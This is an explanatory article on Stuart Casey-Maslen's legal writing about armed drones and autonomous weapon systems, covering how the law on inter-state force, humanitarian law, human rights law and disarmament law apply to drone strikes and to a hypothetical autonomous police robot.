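# Stuart Casey-Maslen on autonomous weapons under human rights and disarmament law

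## Who is Stuart Casey-Maslen, and which bodies of law are applied to weapons?

Stuart Casey-Maslen is an international lawyer who specialises in weapons. He writes about which ones states may hold, when soldiers and police may fire them, and who is responsible for unlawful deaths. Since 2012 he has written about armed drones, which a person controls and fires from a distance, and autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. No single code of international law covers either, and up to four bodies of law can apply to the same weapon. These bodies of law apply in different circumstances and protect different people, and much of Casey-Maslen's writing examines one weapon under each of them in turn.

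### Career

According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) profile *Dr Stuart Casey-Maslen*, his doctorate is in the law of armed conflict, and he also has two master's degrees, one in forensic ballistics and the other in international human rights law. Ballistics is an unusual qualification for an international lawyer, but it suits his writing on weapons. In *Pandora's box*, an article on drone strikes, Casey-Maslen (2012) singles out the thermobaric version of the Hellfire missile because its wide blast raises legal doubts that the ordinary version mostly does not.

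Casey-Maslen has also taken part in making much of the law he writes about. According to the author's note to his *The use of nuclear weapons and human rights*, he attended treaty conferences for UNICEF (the 1996 protocol on landmines and booby-traps), the International Committee of the Red Cross (the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines) and Norwegian People's Aid (the 2008 ban on cluster munitions). He gave the Swiss delegation legal advice during the negotiation of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. In 2017, according to Cambridge Blog's *Stuart Casey-Maslen*, he advised Austria's delegation at the conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, of which Austria was a main promoter. Casey-Maslen (2019), in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, then explained that text article by article.

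By 2012 he was Head of Research at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a research and teaching centre. By November 2016, when the Academy published Casey-Maslen's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* (2016), he was Honorary Professor at the University of Pretoria. The GCSP profile gives that post together with an associate fellowship at the GCSP itself. (The GCSP's notice of his latest book has "Extraordinary Professor" instead.)

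Casey-Maslen's most recent books are about counterterrorism and hybrid warfare rather than autonomous weapons. Cambridge University Press published *International Counterterrorism Law* in 2024, and Hart scheduled the paperback of *Hybrid Warfare under International Law* (2026) for 12 March 2026. *Hybrid Warfare* follows a familiar method, starting with the law on force between states and then working through humanitarian law, law enforcement, counterterrorism law, human rights law and disarmament law. Casey-Maslen ends the book by raising the possibility of a less fragmented set of rules.

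### Four bodies of law

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may use force in or against another state. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids such force. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and the consent of the state where the force is used. This law does not apply to what a government does inside its own borders. As Christof Heyns, Dapo Akande and colleagues explained in their *Written evidence* to the UK Parliament on drones, it protects a state's sovereignty and territorial integrity against another state's military action.

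International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight and applies only to acts connected with an armed conflict. The conflict may be between states or involve an organised armed group, as it did for most of the wartime drone strikes that Casey-Maslen examined in 2012. Under the central rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.

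Civilians are therefore protected from direct attack, and lose that protection only for as long as they take part in the fighting. People who are out of the fight are protected too. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British organisation Article 36, lists among them anyone in the enemy's power, anyone defenceless through wounds, sickness or shipwreck, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Fighters have much less protection. An enemy may kill them, but not with weapons of a kind that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

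(The organisation shares its name with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. That article requires a state to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, a procedure usually called legal review.)

International human rights law sets out what states owe to individuals, including those they suspect of terrorism. The most important provision here is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary deprivation of life and which no state may suspend, even in an emergency. Outside armed conflict, human rights law is the main law for judging whether a killing was lawful. It also applies in war, but lawyers disagree about how much it then adds to humanitarian law.

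Disarmament law consists of treaties that forbid or limit making, holding, transferring or using particular weapons. These treaties bind the states that join them, in peace and in war. *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or Much Ado About Nothing* (2017) places the nuclear ban in a line of "humanitarian" treaties against whole categories of weapons, after the 1997 mine ban and the 2008 cluster munitions ban. A party to the nuclear treaty can break it by acquiring a weapon, even if no one ever fires it. Unlike the other three bodies of law, disarmament law can be broken without there being a particular victim. In a 2012 footnote, Casey-Maslen nonetheless counted elements of disarmament law and human rights law as part of the law applicable in armed conflict, which many people would equate with humanitarian law alone.

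These bodies of law are cumulative. Heyns and colleagues stress that a drone strike must comply with the law on inter-state force (*jus ad bellum*), humanitarian law and human rights law, so far as each applies. A state with a good claim of self-defence, or an invitation from the local government, satisfies only the first of these, and the killing may still be unlawful under the others.

### The law-enforcement standard

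Law enforcement is the use of state power outside the conduct of hostilities. Police do most of it, but soldiers do it too. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) cover military authorities and state security forces whenever they exercise police powers. The principles don't regulate combat, but they still matter in wartime because soldiers who man a checkpoint or make an arrest may be policing.

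Casey-Maslen's 2016 account of the standard begins with necessity. Officers must try non-violent means where they can, use force only for a legitimate purpose such as a lawful arrest, use no more of it than the situation reasonably requires, and stop when it is no longer needed. He illustrates this with *Suarez de Guerrero v. Colombia*, which the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the Covenant, decided in 1982. Colombian police had shot dead a group of people whom they suspected of a kidnapping some days earlier, apparently without warning or a chance to surrender. The Committee found an arbitrary deprivation of life.

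Proportionality then limits even necessary force. If an officer can stop an unarmed thief from escaping only by shooting, the shot is necessary in the ordinary sense but still unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005) that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who threatens nobody's life, even if he gets away as a result.

For firearms the governing text is Principle 9 of the Basic Principles, and its two sentences do different work. Under the first, officials may use firearms against people:

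- in self-defence or defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life;
- to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape.

Even then, less extreme means must be insufficient. The second sentence permits shooting to kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

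Casey-Maslen insists that the two standards are different. In 2012 he argued that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had treated them as one when it accepted lethal force against a threat of serious injury, and he thought that Nils Melzer and Noam Lubell, two leading writers on targeted killing, had made similar errors. He is plainly right about the wording, because a threat of serious injury may justify firing a gun, but the second sentence mentions only life.

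Casey-Maslen treats imminence as a further condition of any intentional killing, meaning that the threat to life must be about to materialise. This is an inference from Principle 9, because the word "imminent" appears in its first sentence, attached to self-defence, but not in its second, on intentional killing. His reading is the natural one, since it is hard to see how killing could be strictly unavoidable while there is still time to do something else.

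The 2016 paper adds precaution to necessity and proportionality. Precaution requires the authorities to plan an operation so as to minimise the chance that anyone has to shoot. The European Court first set out this duty in *McCann v. United kingdom* in 1995, when it examined how the authorities had planned and controlled an anti-terrorist operation as well as what the soldiers did at the end of it.

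The Basic Principles are not a treaty. A UN crime congress in Havana adopted them in the absence of the United States, and the General Assembly later welcomed them without a vote. Still, Casey-Maslen argues that necessity, proportionality and precaution bind every state as general principles of law, and he notes that the European and Inter-American human rights courts both cite the Basic Principles as authoritative.

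That argument looks strong for the general principles but weaker for the strict limit on intentional killing. As he acknowledged in 2012, the US Supreme Court set a looser test in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). It allows an officer to use deadly force if a suspect would otherwise escape and the officer has good reason ("probable cause") to think that the suspect threatens to injure someone seriously. Australia and the United Kingdom support the stricter standard.

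### Three meanings of proportionality

The same word does three jobs in this area, and Casey-Maslen takes some trouble to keep them apart.

In *jus ad bellum*, proportionality limits the scale of force in self-defence. Casey-Maslen takes the usual explanation from the International Law Commission's rapporteur Roberto Ago: the defender's force must fit the purpose of halting and repelling the attack, but need not match the attack in size. The International Court of Justice has not strictly followed that test. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, it considered American operations against Iran that followed the mining of one US warship, which was badly damaged without loss of life. The Court compared the size of the response with the size of the injury and found the response disproportionate.

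Under humanitarian law, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The death of the fighter under attack does not count as part of that harm.

Under human rights law, proportionality limits what an official may do to the person targeted, based on the threat that person poses.

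Suppose a state fires a missile at a militant who is driving alone on an empty road in a neighbouring country. Under *jus ad bellum*, the test is whether force of that kind and scale is a proportionate response to an armed attack on the state. If there is an armed conflict and the driver is a lawful target, the strike satisfies the rule of proportionality in attack because there are no civilians to harm. If there is no armed conflict, the law-enforcement standard applies, and the strike is unlawful unless killing the driver was the only way to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. A government lawyer who calls the strike "proportionate" could mean that it meets any one of these three tests.

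### Drones and autonomous weapon systems

An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries weapons. An operator, perhaps thousands of miles away, watches its video feed and decides when to fire. With an autonomous weapon system, no person makes that decision. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives the US Defense Department's definition, which covers any system that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

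Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on the vehicle that carries it. A drone that navigates by itself but waits for a human order to shoot is still classed as an armed drone, while a gun bolted to the ground may be autonomous. Automatic aiming is not enough to make a weapon autonomous either. JURIST mentions the Bullfrog, a system selected by the US Marine Corps in July 2026 that detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically points firearms at them. Whether it meets the definition depends on whether a person must still approve each shot.

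In 2012, fully autonomous drones were still mostly a forecast. Casey-Maslen quoted a 2009 Pentagon document predicting that humans would keep full control of the decision to fire for a significant period, and he discussed such drones mainly in his conclusion. His analysis of drone strikes assumes that a court could examine the choices of the people involved (the operator, the spotters and the lawyer who authorises the strike), so it cannot simply be applied to a machine that makes the choice itself.

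### Who wrote what

Casey-Maslen often works in teams, so his colleagues' arguments can easily be mistaken for his. According to the Geneva Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, the researchers on the project of that name were Casey-Maslen, Milena Costas Trascasas and Nathalie Weizmann. The Academy held an expert meeting with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and closed the project in December 2015.

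Its main publication, Weizmann and Costas Trascasas's *Autonomous weapon systems under international law*, had appeared in November 2014 as Academy Briefing No. 8. The briefing credits Weizmann as author, with a contribution from Costas Trascasas, while the Academy's website and a Geneva library catalogue list both women as authors. None of the three sources lists Casey-Maslen. Briefing No. 9, of May 2017, is by Maya Brehm and belongs to a separate project, the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*.

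The book that followed, Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and colleagues' *Drones and other unmanned weapons systems under international law* (2018), has four authors. Each of its eight chapters has a single author, and Casey-Maslen wrote five of them.

| Chapter | Subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction: development, use and transfer of unmanned weapons systems | Stuart Casey-Maslen |
| 2 | Legality of armed unmanned systems in law enforcement | Stuart Casey-Maslen |
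| 3 | Armed unmanned weapons systems under *jus ad bellum* | Stuart Casey-Maslen |
| 4 | Armed drones and the law of armed conflict | Nathalie Weizmann |
| 5 | Ensuring that fully autonomous weapons systems comply with distinction | Maziar Homayounnejad |
| 6 | Unmanned weapons systems and the right to life | Stuart Casey-Maslen |
| 7 | Corporate liability as an alternative path to accountability | Hilary Stauffer |
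| 8 | Autonomous weapons systems and international criminal law | Stuart Casey-Maslen |

A reference to "Casey-Maslen and others" on how an autonomous weapon could respect the rule of distinction therefore very likely refers to Homayounnejad. Attribution needs the same care for *Weapons under International Human Rights Law* (2014), which Casey-Maslen edited, and for a 2021 chapter on autonomous weapons and the right to life, which he wrote with Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

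## When is a drone strike lawful, and does human rights law still apply in war?

In his 2012 article *Pandora's box*, Casey-Maslen examines drone strikes under *jus ad bellum*, humanitarian law and human rights law. Roughly, he concludes that a battlefield strike can be lawful on the same terms as any other air strike, while a strike elsewhere usually breaks human rights law. A strike across a border needs a further justification in either case. He also thinks human rights law still applies in war and can sometimes forbid a killing that humanitarian law allows, which is the more contested part of the article.

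### Crossing a border

A state that fires a missile into another state without that state's consent breaks the general ban on force unless it has a recognised excuse. If the strike is also an "armed attack", the victim state has a right of self-defence. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice judged this by the "scale and effects" of an operation and excluded "a mere frontier incident". One missile fired at one car might seem to fall below that threshold.

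Casey-Maslen sees a strong argument that even a small drone strike can be an armed attack. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers the use of "any weapons" by one state against another's territory. In 1988, when nine Israeli commandos killed a Palestinian military strategist at his home in Tunis, the Security Council condemned the raid as aggression by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The raid is a good precedent because it was small, precise and aimed at one man, much like a drone strike. But "aggression" and "armed attack" are separate terms, and the Council did not say that Tunisia could have responded with force.

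The threshold also matters to the state that launches the drone, which will often plead self-defence. Casey-Maslen argues that this plea requires an armed attack or the threat of one, and that the threat of an isolated, limited terrorist attack is not enough. He thinks this could matter especially for Israel's strikes on Palestinian territory. There is some tension in his position, because if a missile that kills one man is an armed attack, it is hard to see why a bomb that kills thirty people is not. He concedes that the precise threshold is uncertain.

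Most drone targets belong to armed groups, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can claim self-defence against a group. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice appeared to limit self-defence to attacks by states. Casey-Maslen reads the passage more narrowly because the Court also noted that the threat came from territory Israel controlled, and contrasted this with the situation after 11 September 2001, when the Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence. On this reading, a state could still claim self-defence against a group operating from abroad. The Court avoided the question again in 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda.

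Heyns, Akande and colleagues are more definite in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, an article on armed drones. They argue that states have used force against groups abroad so widely since 2001, and so regularly called it self-defence, that the law appears to have changed. But they consider force necessary only if the state where the group is based is unable or unwilling to stop the group's attacks, and the state planning to use force may first have to ask it to act. They add that the right of self-defence lapses once the group no longer poses an immediate or imminent threat, since it would otherwise permit perpetual war.

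Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Casey-Maslen suggests that a drone strike is lawful self-defence only if the state reports it, and he knew of no state that had done so. Taken literally, this would make every unreported strike that relied on self-defence unlawful. Heyns and colleagues disagree. They argue that failing to report breaches a duty but does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, though it is evidence that the state may not have believed its own claim. Their view is better because the International Court of Justice has treated a missing report as one factor among others.

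Consent avoids these problems, and the United States has relied on it in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Pakistan's position in 2012 was ambiguous, because its foreign ministry called the strikes illegal while its intelligence service reportedly helped with them. Casey-Maslen described this as apparent acquiescence. Heyns and colleagues think that consent may be secret but must come from the highest authorities, in advance, and cannot be implied, so help from an intelligence agency would not be enough.

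### On the battlefield

Casey-Maslen says using drones on a battlefield may be "relatively uncontroversial", because in practice it may differ little from firing a cruise missile or bombing from an aircraft. Each strike must still follow the ordinary rules of humanitarian law.

Attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Drones have some advantages in meeting this duty. An operator can watch for civilians until the last minutes or even seconds before a strike, and most of the missiles have a smaller blast than the bombs a fighter jet typically drops. Some targets seem to carry tracking devices, and in Afghanistan troops on the ground sometimes also watched the target.

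But an operator can misread clear video. In February 2010 an American airstrike in Afghanistan killed 23 civilians and wounded twelve after a Predator drone crew in Nevada gave reports that a military investigation called "inaccurate and unprofessional". Officials said analysts watching the same video had twice sent messages that children were visible. Heyns and colleagues say a drone's ability to watch a target for a long time arguably makes the duty stricter, since an attacker who can easily learn more about a target has less excuse for not doing so.

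Distinction is harder to apply because most wartime strikes have taken place in conflicts with armed groups. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), people can be targeted at any time if their continuing role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. Others connected with the group keep the ordinary protection of civilians. Casey-Maslen reports the criticism that this "continuous combat function" does not appear in the treaties, but his examples follow the guidance. He considers an Al Qaeda member planning an attack on American forces in Afghanistan a lawful target there, but not the man's wife and children.

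Drug traffickers are not lawful targets either. In 2009 the Pentagon reportedly added some fifty Afghan drug lords, whom it suspected of funding the Taliban, to a target list that then held 367 names. Casey-Maslen argues that funding a war does not amount to fighting in it. He also cites a press report that the Obama administration counted all military-age males killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. This method was for counting the dead rather than choosing targets, but it reverses the rule that anyone whose status is in doubt is presumed civilian, and it makes official claims of few civilian deaths hard to trust.

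Casey-Maslen uses two strikes to show how states differ over proportionality in attack. On 25 March 2011 a British Reaper drone attacked two pick-up trucks in Helmand, Afghanistan. The strike killed two insurgents and four Afghan civilians, injured two other civilians, and destroyed a significant quantity of explosives. The international force in Afghanistan investigated and found that the crew had followed British procedures and rules of engagement. An unnamed source, apparently in the Ministry of Defence, told the *Guardian* that the attack would not have happened if the British had known about the civilians. Casey-Maslen infers that Britain would have considered such an attack disproportionate.

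The other strike was in Pakistan. On 23 June 2009 the CIA killed Khwaz Wali Mehsud, a mid-ranking commander of the Pakistani Taliban, and planned to use his body as bait for the movement's leader, Baitullah Mehsud, who was likely to attend the funeral. Up to 5,000 people came, many of them civilians. American drones attacked again and killed up to 83 people, reportedly including 45 civilians, among them ten children and four tribal leaders. Baitullah Mehsud escaped unharmed but reportedly died with his wife in another CIA strike six weeks later.

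Casey-Maslen says that the funeral strike raises "very serious questions" about the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which understates the problem. The test is what the attacker expects beforehand. The attackers only hoped that the leader would be there, but anyone who bombs a funeral of that size expects to kill civilians.

In the Reaper case, by contrast, the strike did not break the proportionality rule if the crew did not expect civilian deaths. The issue is then whether the crew could have found out that civilians would die, which is a matter of precautions.

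The comparison is weak evidence that Britain and the United States apply different standards. It compares two ordinary insurgents with the head of the Pakistani Taliban, and its only source for the British view is one anonymous remark, which may describe policy rather than law.

### A war without a battlefield

All these rules apply only when a strike is linked to an armed conflict. Casey-Maslen accepts that link for strikes that support Pakistan's own war against the Pakistani Taliban, and for strikes on fighters who raid Afghanistan from Pakistan. He is much less sure about strikes on Al Qaeda suspects elsewhere, because a "terrorist" on a list is not necessarily taking part in any particular war.

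The American government took a broader view. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2010 that American targeting complied with "all applicable law, including the laws of war". In March 2012 the Attorney General, Eric Holder, said that the government's legal authority was not limited to the battlefields of Afghanistan. He said it could lawfully kill an American citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of Al Qaeda or "associated forces" and was actively planning to kill Americans. His conditions included an imminent threat of violent attack, no feasible way to capture the person, and compliance with law-of-war principles.

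Casey-Maslen objects that Holder was trying to combine the law of policing with the law of war. He asks what "imminent" means, whether foreigners get the same protection as Americans, and how the policy fits with the drone killings of many low- and mid-level fighters in Pakistan. His main objection is that a promise to follow the principles of the law of war does not make that law applicable. The US Supreme Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to Osama bin Laden's former driver. But American forces had captured the driver in Afghanistan, and the ruling did not make every Al Qaeda sympathiser in the world a participant in a war.

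Holder's position has a better defence than Casey-Maslen allows. If the United States was in a single armed conflict with Al Qaeda wherever its members were, it could target Al Qaeda's fighters without showing an imminent threat, and Holder's conditions were extra restraints. The dispute therefore depends on whether such a conflict existed.

Heyns and colleagues say that a conflict with an armed group exists only if the group is organised, with something like a command structure, and the violence is more than sporadic. They accept that a conflict might extend over several countries, but only if the enemy is the same group in each. Loosely associated groups do not count as one enemy, and a single drone strike is unlikely to start such a conflict. They cite evidence that the groups calling themselves Al Qaeda had no integrated command. They add that even a global conflict would not by itself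 permit force on any particular state's territory.

### Away from the battlefield

Outside armed conflict, the law-enforcement standard applies, including the requirement of an imminent threat to life. Drones are poorly suited to this standard because their operators cannot arrest anyone and can rarely accept a surrender.

Casey-Maslen's earliest example is a CIA drone strike in Yemen on 3 November 2002. The drone fired one or two Hellfire missiles at a jeep in Marib province, about 160 kilometres east of the capital, destroying it and killing six alleged members of Al Qaeda. They included Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, the suspected mastermind of the October 2000 bombing of the American warship *Cole*.

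Suspicion that a man took part in a bombing two years earlier is a reason to arrest and try him, but it does not show that he is about to kill someone. Casey-Maslen cites Noam Lubell's conclusion that killing al-Harithi violated his right to life. He also quotes Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who held that killing anyone other than the target is an arbitrary deprivation of life. On that view, the other five deaths need their own justifications. Alston concluded that, in general, targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict is "almost never likely to be legal".

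Casey-Maslen allows a narrow exception. He accepts that British police may shoot a suspected suicide bomber dead, because such a person threatens life and the threat is probably imminent. But he recalls Jean Charles de Menezes, an unarmed man whom London police mistook for a suicide bomber and killed in 2005. He thinks the case shows that fatal mistakes can happen even when the police keep a suspect under constant surveillance.

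Imminence has two meanings here, which governments have confused. Under *jus ad bellum*, a state may claim that an armed attack on it is imminent, while human rights law requires that the person targeted be about to take a life. Heyns and colleagues insist that a cross-border strike outside war must meet both tests if it relies on anticipatory self-defence. They criticise a 2013 US Justice Department paper for treating the two tests as one, and reject the idea that past involvement in planning attacks is enough to show imminence.

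Casey-Maslen's article largely passes over whether a human rights treaty protects someone whom a foreign state kills from the air. In *Bankovic* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that people killed when NATO bombed a Serbian radio station were not within the attacking states' jurisdiction. Heyns and colleagues answer that later judgments have narrowed *Bankovic*, and that the customary right not to be killed arbitrarily seems to have no territorial limit. The United States denies that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies abroad. Victims may therefore find it hard to bring a case even when they have a good argument.

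American strikes continued long after 2012. Dvaladze, Jansen and Zwijnenburg (2018), in *Human Rights and Human Realities*, a report for the peace organisation PAX, cite the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of at least 4,737 confirmed American strikes between 2004 and 2018, which killed up to 10,667 people, including up to 1,551 civilians. By 2018 Turkey and Iran were using armed drones they had built themselves, while Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq were using Chinese ones. Dvaladze and colleagues feared that other states would copy the Americans' obscure targeting policies.

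### Human rights law in war

Modern arguments about how much human rights law adds to humanitarian law in war mostly begin with the International Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court held that the right to life continues during hostilities, rejecting several states' argument that the Covenant did not apply in war. It then said that the test of an arbitrary killing comes from the "applicable *lex specialis*", the more specific law, which in war is humanitarian law. On a simple reading, a killing that complies with humanitarian law can therefore never violate the right to life.

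Casey-Maslen gives several reasons to doubt that reading:

- Humanitarian law did not even answer the question before the Court, which could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence.
- The Court's later statements were more nuanced. In 2004 it said that some matters may fall under both bodies of law, and its 2005 judgment on Congo left out the words *lex specialis*.
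- The Court's phrase "law applicable in armed conflict" covers more than humanitarian law.
- "Arbitrarily", in the Covenant, suggests injustice and unreasonableness as well as illegality.

The second reason is weaker than the others, since a court may leave out a phrase without abandoning the idea.

Alston would use human rights law only where humanitarian law is unclear or doesn't cover the issue. Casey-Maslen goes further. He agrees with the legal scholar Marko Milanović, who gave a "cautious 'yes'" when considering whether human rights law can add requirements to a killing that humanitarian law permits. Those requirements could be stricter than humanitarian law but looser than the rules for peacetime policing. Casey-Maslen doesn't give a worked example of a killing that would be lawful under humanitarian law but fail these added requirements.

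The obvious candidate is an enemy fighter whom soldiers could safely capture. The ICRC's guidance says that killing an adversary would "defy basic notions of humanity" where there is manifestly no need for lethal force. Critics reply that states already weighed military necessity against humanity when they wrote the rules, so nobody should weigh them again for each target. That reply is strong in a firefight but weaker for a planned strike on a man whom an operator has watched for days. In a planned strike, though, the real choice comes earlier, when commanders decide whether to send a drone or a team that could arrest him. Heyns and colleagues thought it too early to say which side would prevail.

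Schabas (2023), in *The Right to Life in Armed Conflict*, rejects the *lex specialis* approach. He argues that the maxim makes sense when one lawmaker has passed two conflicting rules, because one can presume the lawmaker meant them to fit together. But states wrote the human rights treaties and the laws of war separately, so the presumption has little force. Following later research by Milanović, Schabas thinks the Court probably took the idea from Britain's written pleadings.

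In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee issued General Comment No. 36, an interpretation of the right to life that Casey-Maslen did not have in 2012. The Committee said that human rights law and humanitarian law are complementary. It described killings that comply with humanitarian law as "in general, not arbitrary", and Schabas points out that "in general" leaves room for exceptions. The Committee also wanted states to disclose whether they had considered less harmful alternatives to an attack. The comment supports Casey-Maslen's position but does not prove it, because the Committee did not say what the exceptions on the battlefield were.

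It did name one exception of another kind, under which a state that commits aggression automatically violates the right to life of the people it kills, even if it obeys every rule of humanitarian law. Schabas would extend this protection to soldiers defending their country. If Casey-Maslen is right that a single unjustified drone strike may amount to aggression, then every death it causes would violate the right to life, however careful the targeting, and *jus ad bellum* and human rights law would no longer be entirely separate tests.

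### Killings and weapons

Casey-Maslen argues that human rights law may make a particular killing in war unlawful, but he does not suggest that it can generally outlaw a weapon that humanitarian law generally permits. His examples are tear gas and expanding bullets, which humanitarian law forbids armies to use in combat but which police may use consistently with human rights law. If human rights law decided which weapons were lawful in war, someone could argue that soldiers should have them too, and civilian standards would then weaken the law of war.

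This is a good argument against replacing the rules on weapons with human rights law. It is a weaker argument against applying human rights law in addition to those rules, because the ban on tear gas in combat would still stand if a weapon had to satisfy both bodies of law. Casey-Maslen says only that one could make this argument.

Two years later the book he edited, *Weapons under International Human Rights Law*, made what sounds like a much bigger claim. According to its summary, which Roy (2014), in *OUVRAGE : S. Casey-Maslen (ed.), Weapons Under International Human Rights Law*, reproduced, human rights law offers an "overarching" framework to help determine whether the use of any weapon is lawful, and whether its supply is. In law enforcement it is the primary frame of reference. The book has sixteen contributors, so the claim isn't necessarily the view of each. Casey-Maslen wrote five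 of the nineteen chapters alone and two with others, including the chapter on weapons in armed conflict, which he wrote with Sharon Weill. (Natalia Jevglevskaja later reviewed the book, and *Weapons under International Human Rights Law edited by Stuart Casey-Maslen* (2018) appeared in the *Finnish Yearbook of International Law*.)

The summary is consistent with the 2012 article. It says that human rights law "embraces" humanitarian and disarmament law on weapons, which suggests that human rights law incorporates their rules rather than overriding them. Tear gas would then remain forbidden in combat but available to police. This is close to the International Court of Justice's 1996 position that the right to life still applies in war, but the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing violates it. Calling human rights law "overarching" therefore changes the outcome in war only if human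 rights law sometimes adds a condition of its own, as Casey-Maslen thinks it can for killings.

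## Can a machine's decision to use force respect the right to life?

The law on policing is stricter than the law of war. A soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep, but a police officer may shoot someone only in response to what that person is doing at that moment. A machine that picks its own targets is therefore harder to justify in policing than in war.

Casey-Maslen has written about both police force and unmanned weapons. In *Police use of force under international law*, Casey-Maslen and Connolly (2017) cover firearms and "less-lethal" weapons in separate chapters, then protests, custody, counterterrorism, private security and piracy. Andreescu (2021), reviewing the book, notes that they discuss international standards and critically examine national ones. In a 2018 book on unmanned weapons, written with colleagues, Casey-Maslen gave law enforcement and the right to life a chapter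 each. His 2012 article already contained the test that a police robot would have to meet.

### Shooting and killing

In 2012 Casey-Maslen complained that other lawyers confused Principle 9's threshold for firing at a person with its stricter threshold for killing on purpose, which requires a threat to life. The confusion persists in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report on autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The report states that police may use firearms only when lives are at risk, then immediately quotes the rule, which also lets them fire at someone who threatens serious injury. Elsewhere Human Rights Watch accepts lethal force to "prevent serious injuries", which is too permissive if the officer intends to kill.

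British police tactics illustrate the difference. London officers used to fire at a suspect's body, usually twice, to "disable and overwhelm" him. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the London police sent teams to countries that had suffered suicide bombings, and in 2002 they adopted a policy of destroying a suspected bomber's brain instantly, partly because a shot to the chest might set off the bomb. Either kind of shot may kill, but only the second policy requires the officer to intend to kill. Casey-Maslen thinks that policy meets the higher threshold.

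### A robot at a cordon

In an invented example, police have closed a street and posted an armed robot at the cordon. The robot decides for itself whether to fire. A man walks towards it with a dark object in his hand and does not stop.

The object might be a phone or a pistol. Companies sell video software that they claim can recognise weapons, but Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine can correctly interpret a tone of voice or a facial expression. It adds that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine, so the man might look threatening only because the robot frightens him. Even if the object is a pistol, somebody must be in imminent danger. Principle 9 covers self-defence and the defence of others against death or serious injury, and a robot can suffer neither, so a threat to the robot alone is no ground for shooting the man.

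Because the robot is expendable, it also has more alternatives to shooting. It can back away, stand in the man's path, or wait to see what he is holding, which could get an officer killed. If the robot misjudges him, the police lose only a machine. The law should therefore require the robot to hold back longer than an officer before shooting. Human Rights Watch objects that officers often talk people down, and in 2025 it saw little prospect of a machine that could do the same. That prediction seems weak, since software can already hold a conversation. In any case, an officer could speak through the robot's loudspeaker.

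The Basic Principles also require officials to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it. Officials may leave out the warning if it would put them at undue risk, endanger someone else or be pointless. The first exception can hardly apply to a robot, so a robot should nearly always give a warning unless a bystander is in danger. But the person being warned may be deaf, or may not realise that the robot is talking to them, and the robot would have to detect this.

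Intent is the most difficult part. Suppose the man aims a pistol at a passer-by and the robot shoots him in the chest. The robot has no intentions that the law recognises, so a court would have to consider the intentions of the people who set its rules for firing. If they programmed it to aim at the head, they decided to kill before the man arrived, and would have to show that killing was strictly unavoidable in a situation they had never seen. If they programmed it to aim at the body, they could say they only wanted to stop him and claim the lower threshold, although he may well die either way. Casey-Maslen's distinction works well for an officer with a gun, but it gives a machine's programmers an easy way to avoid the higher threshold. One remedy would be to apply that threshold whenever death is likely.

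A police robot could still, in principle, fire lawfully, but only at people who were about to kill someone, after any feasible warning, and when nothing else would work. However, a robot that an officer controlled remotely would keep the police just as safe and leave the decision to a person who could see the situation. The argument for autonomy in policing therefore depends on rare emergencies in which a human operator would be too slow.

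This reasoning isn't needed for protests. In General Comment No. 37 of 2020, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the UN Human Rights Committee said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons during an assembly, and it made no exception for machines that perform well.

### A question about certainty

In *Autonomous Use of Force*, Casey-Maslen and Christof Heyns (2021) consider whether one can be certain that autonomous force in the conduct of hostilities is "unequivocally negative" for the right to life. The work is a fifteen-page chapter in Casey-Maslen's *The Right to Life under International Law* (2021). Its published summary describes the discussion as dispassionate but doesn't give the answer.

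Casey-Maslen had sounded more alarmed in 2012. He called the prospect of drones making their own targeting decisions "of even greater concern" than the unresolved questions about existing drone strikes, because it was unclear who would be responsible for unlawful deaths.

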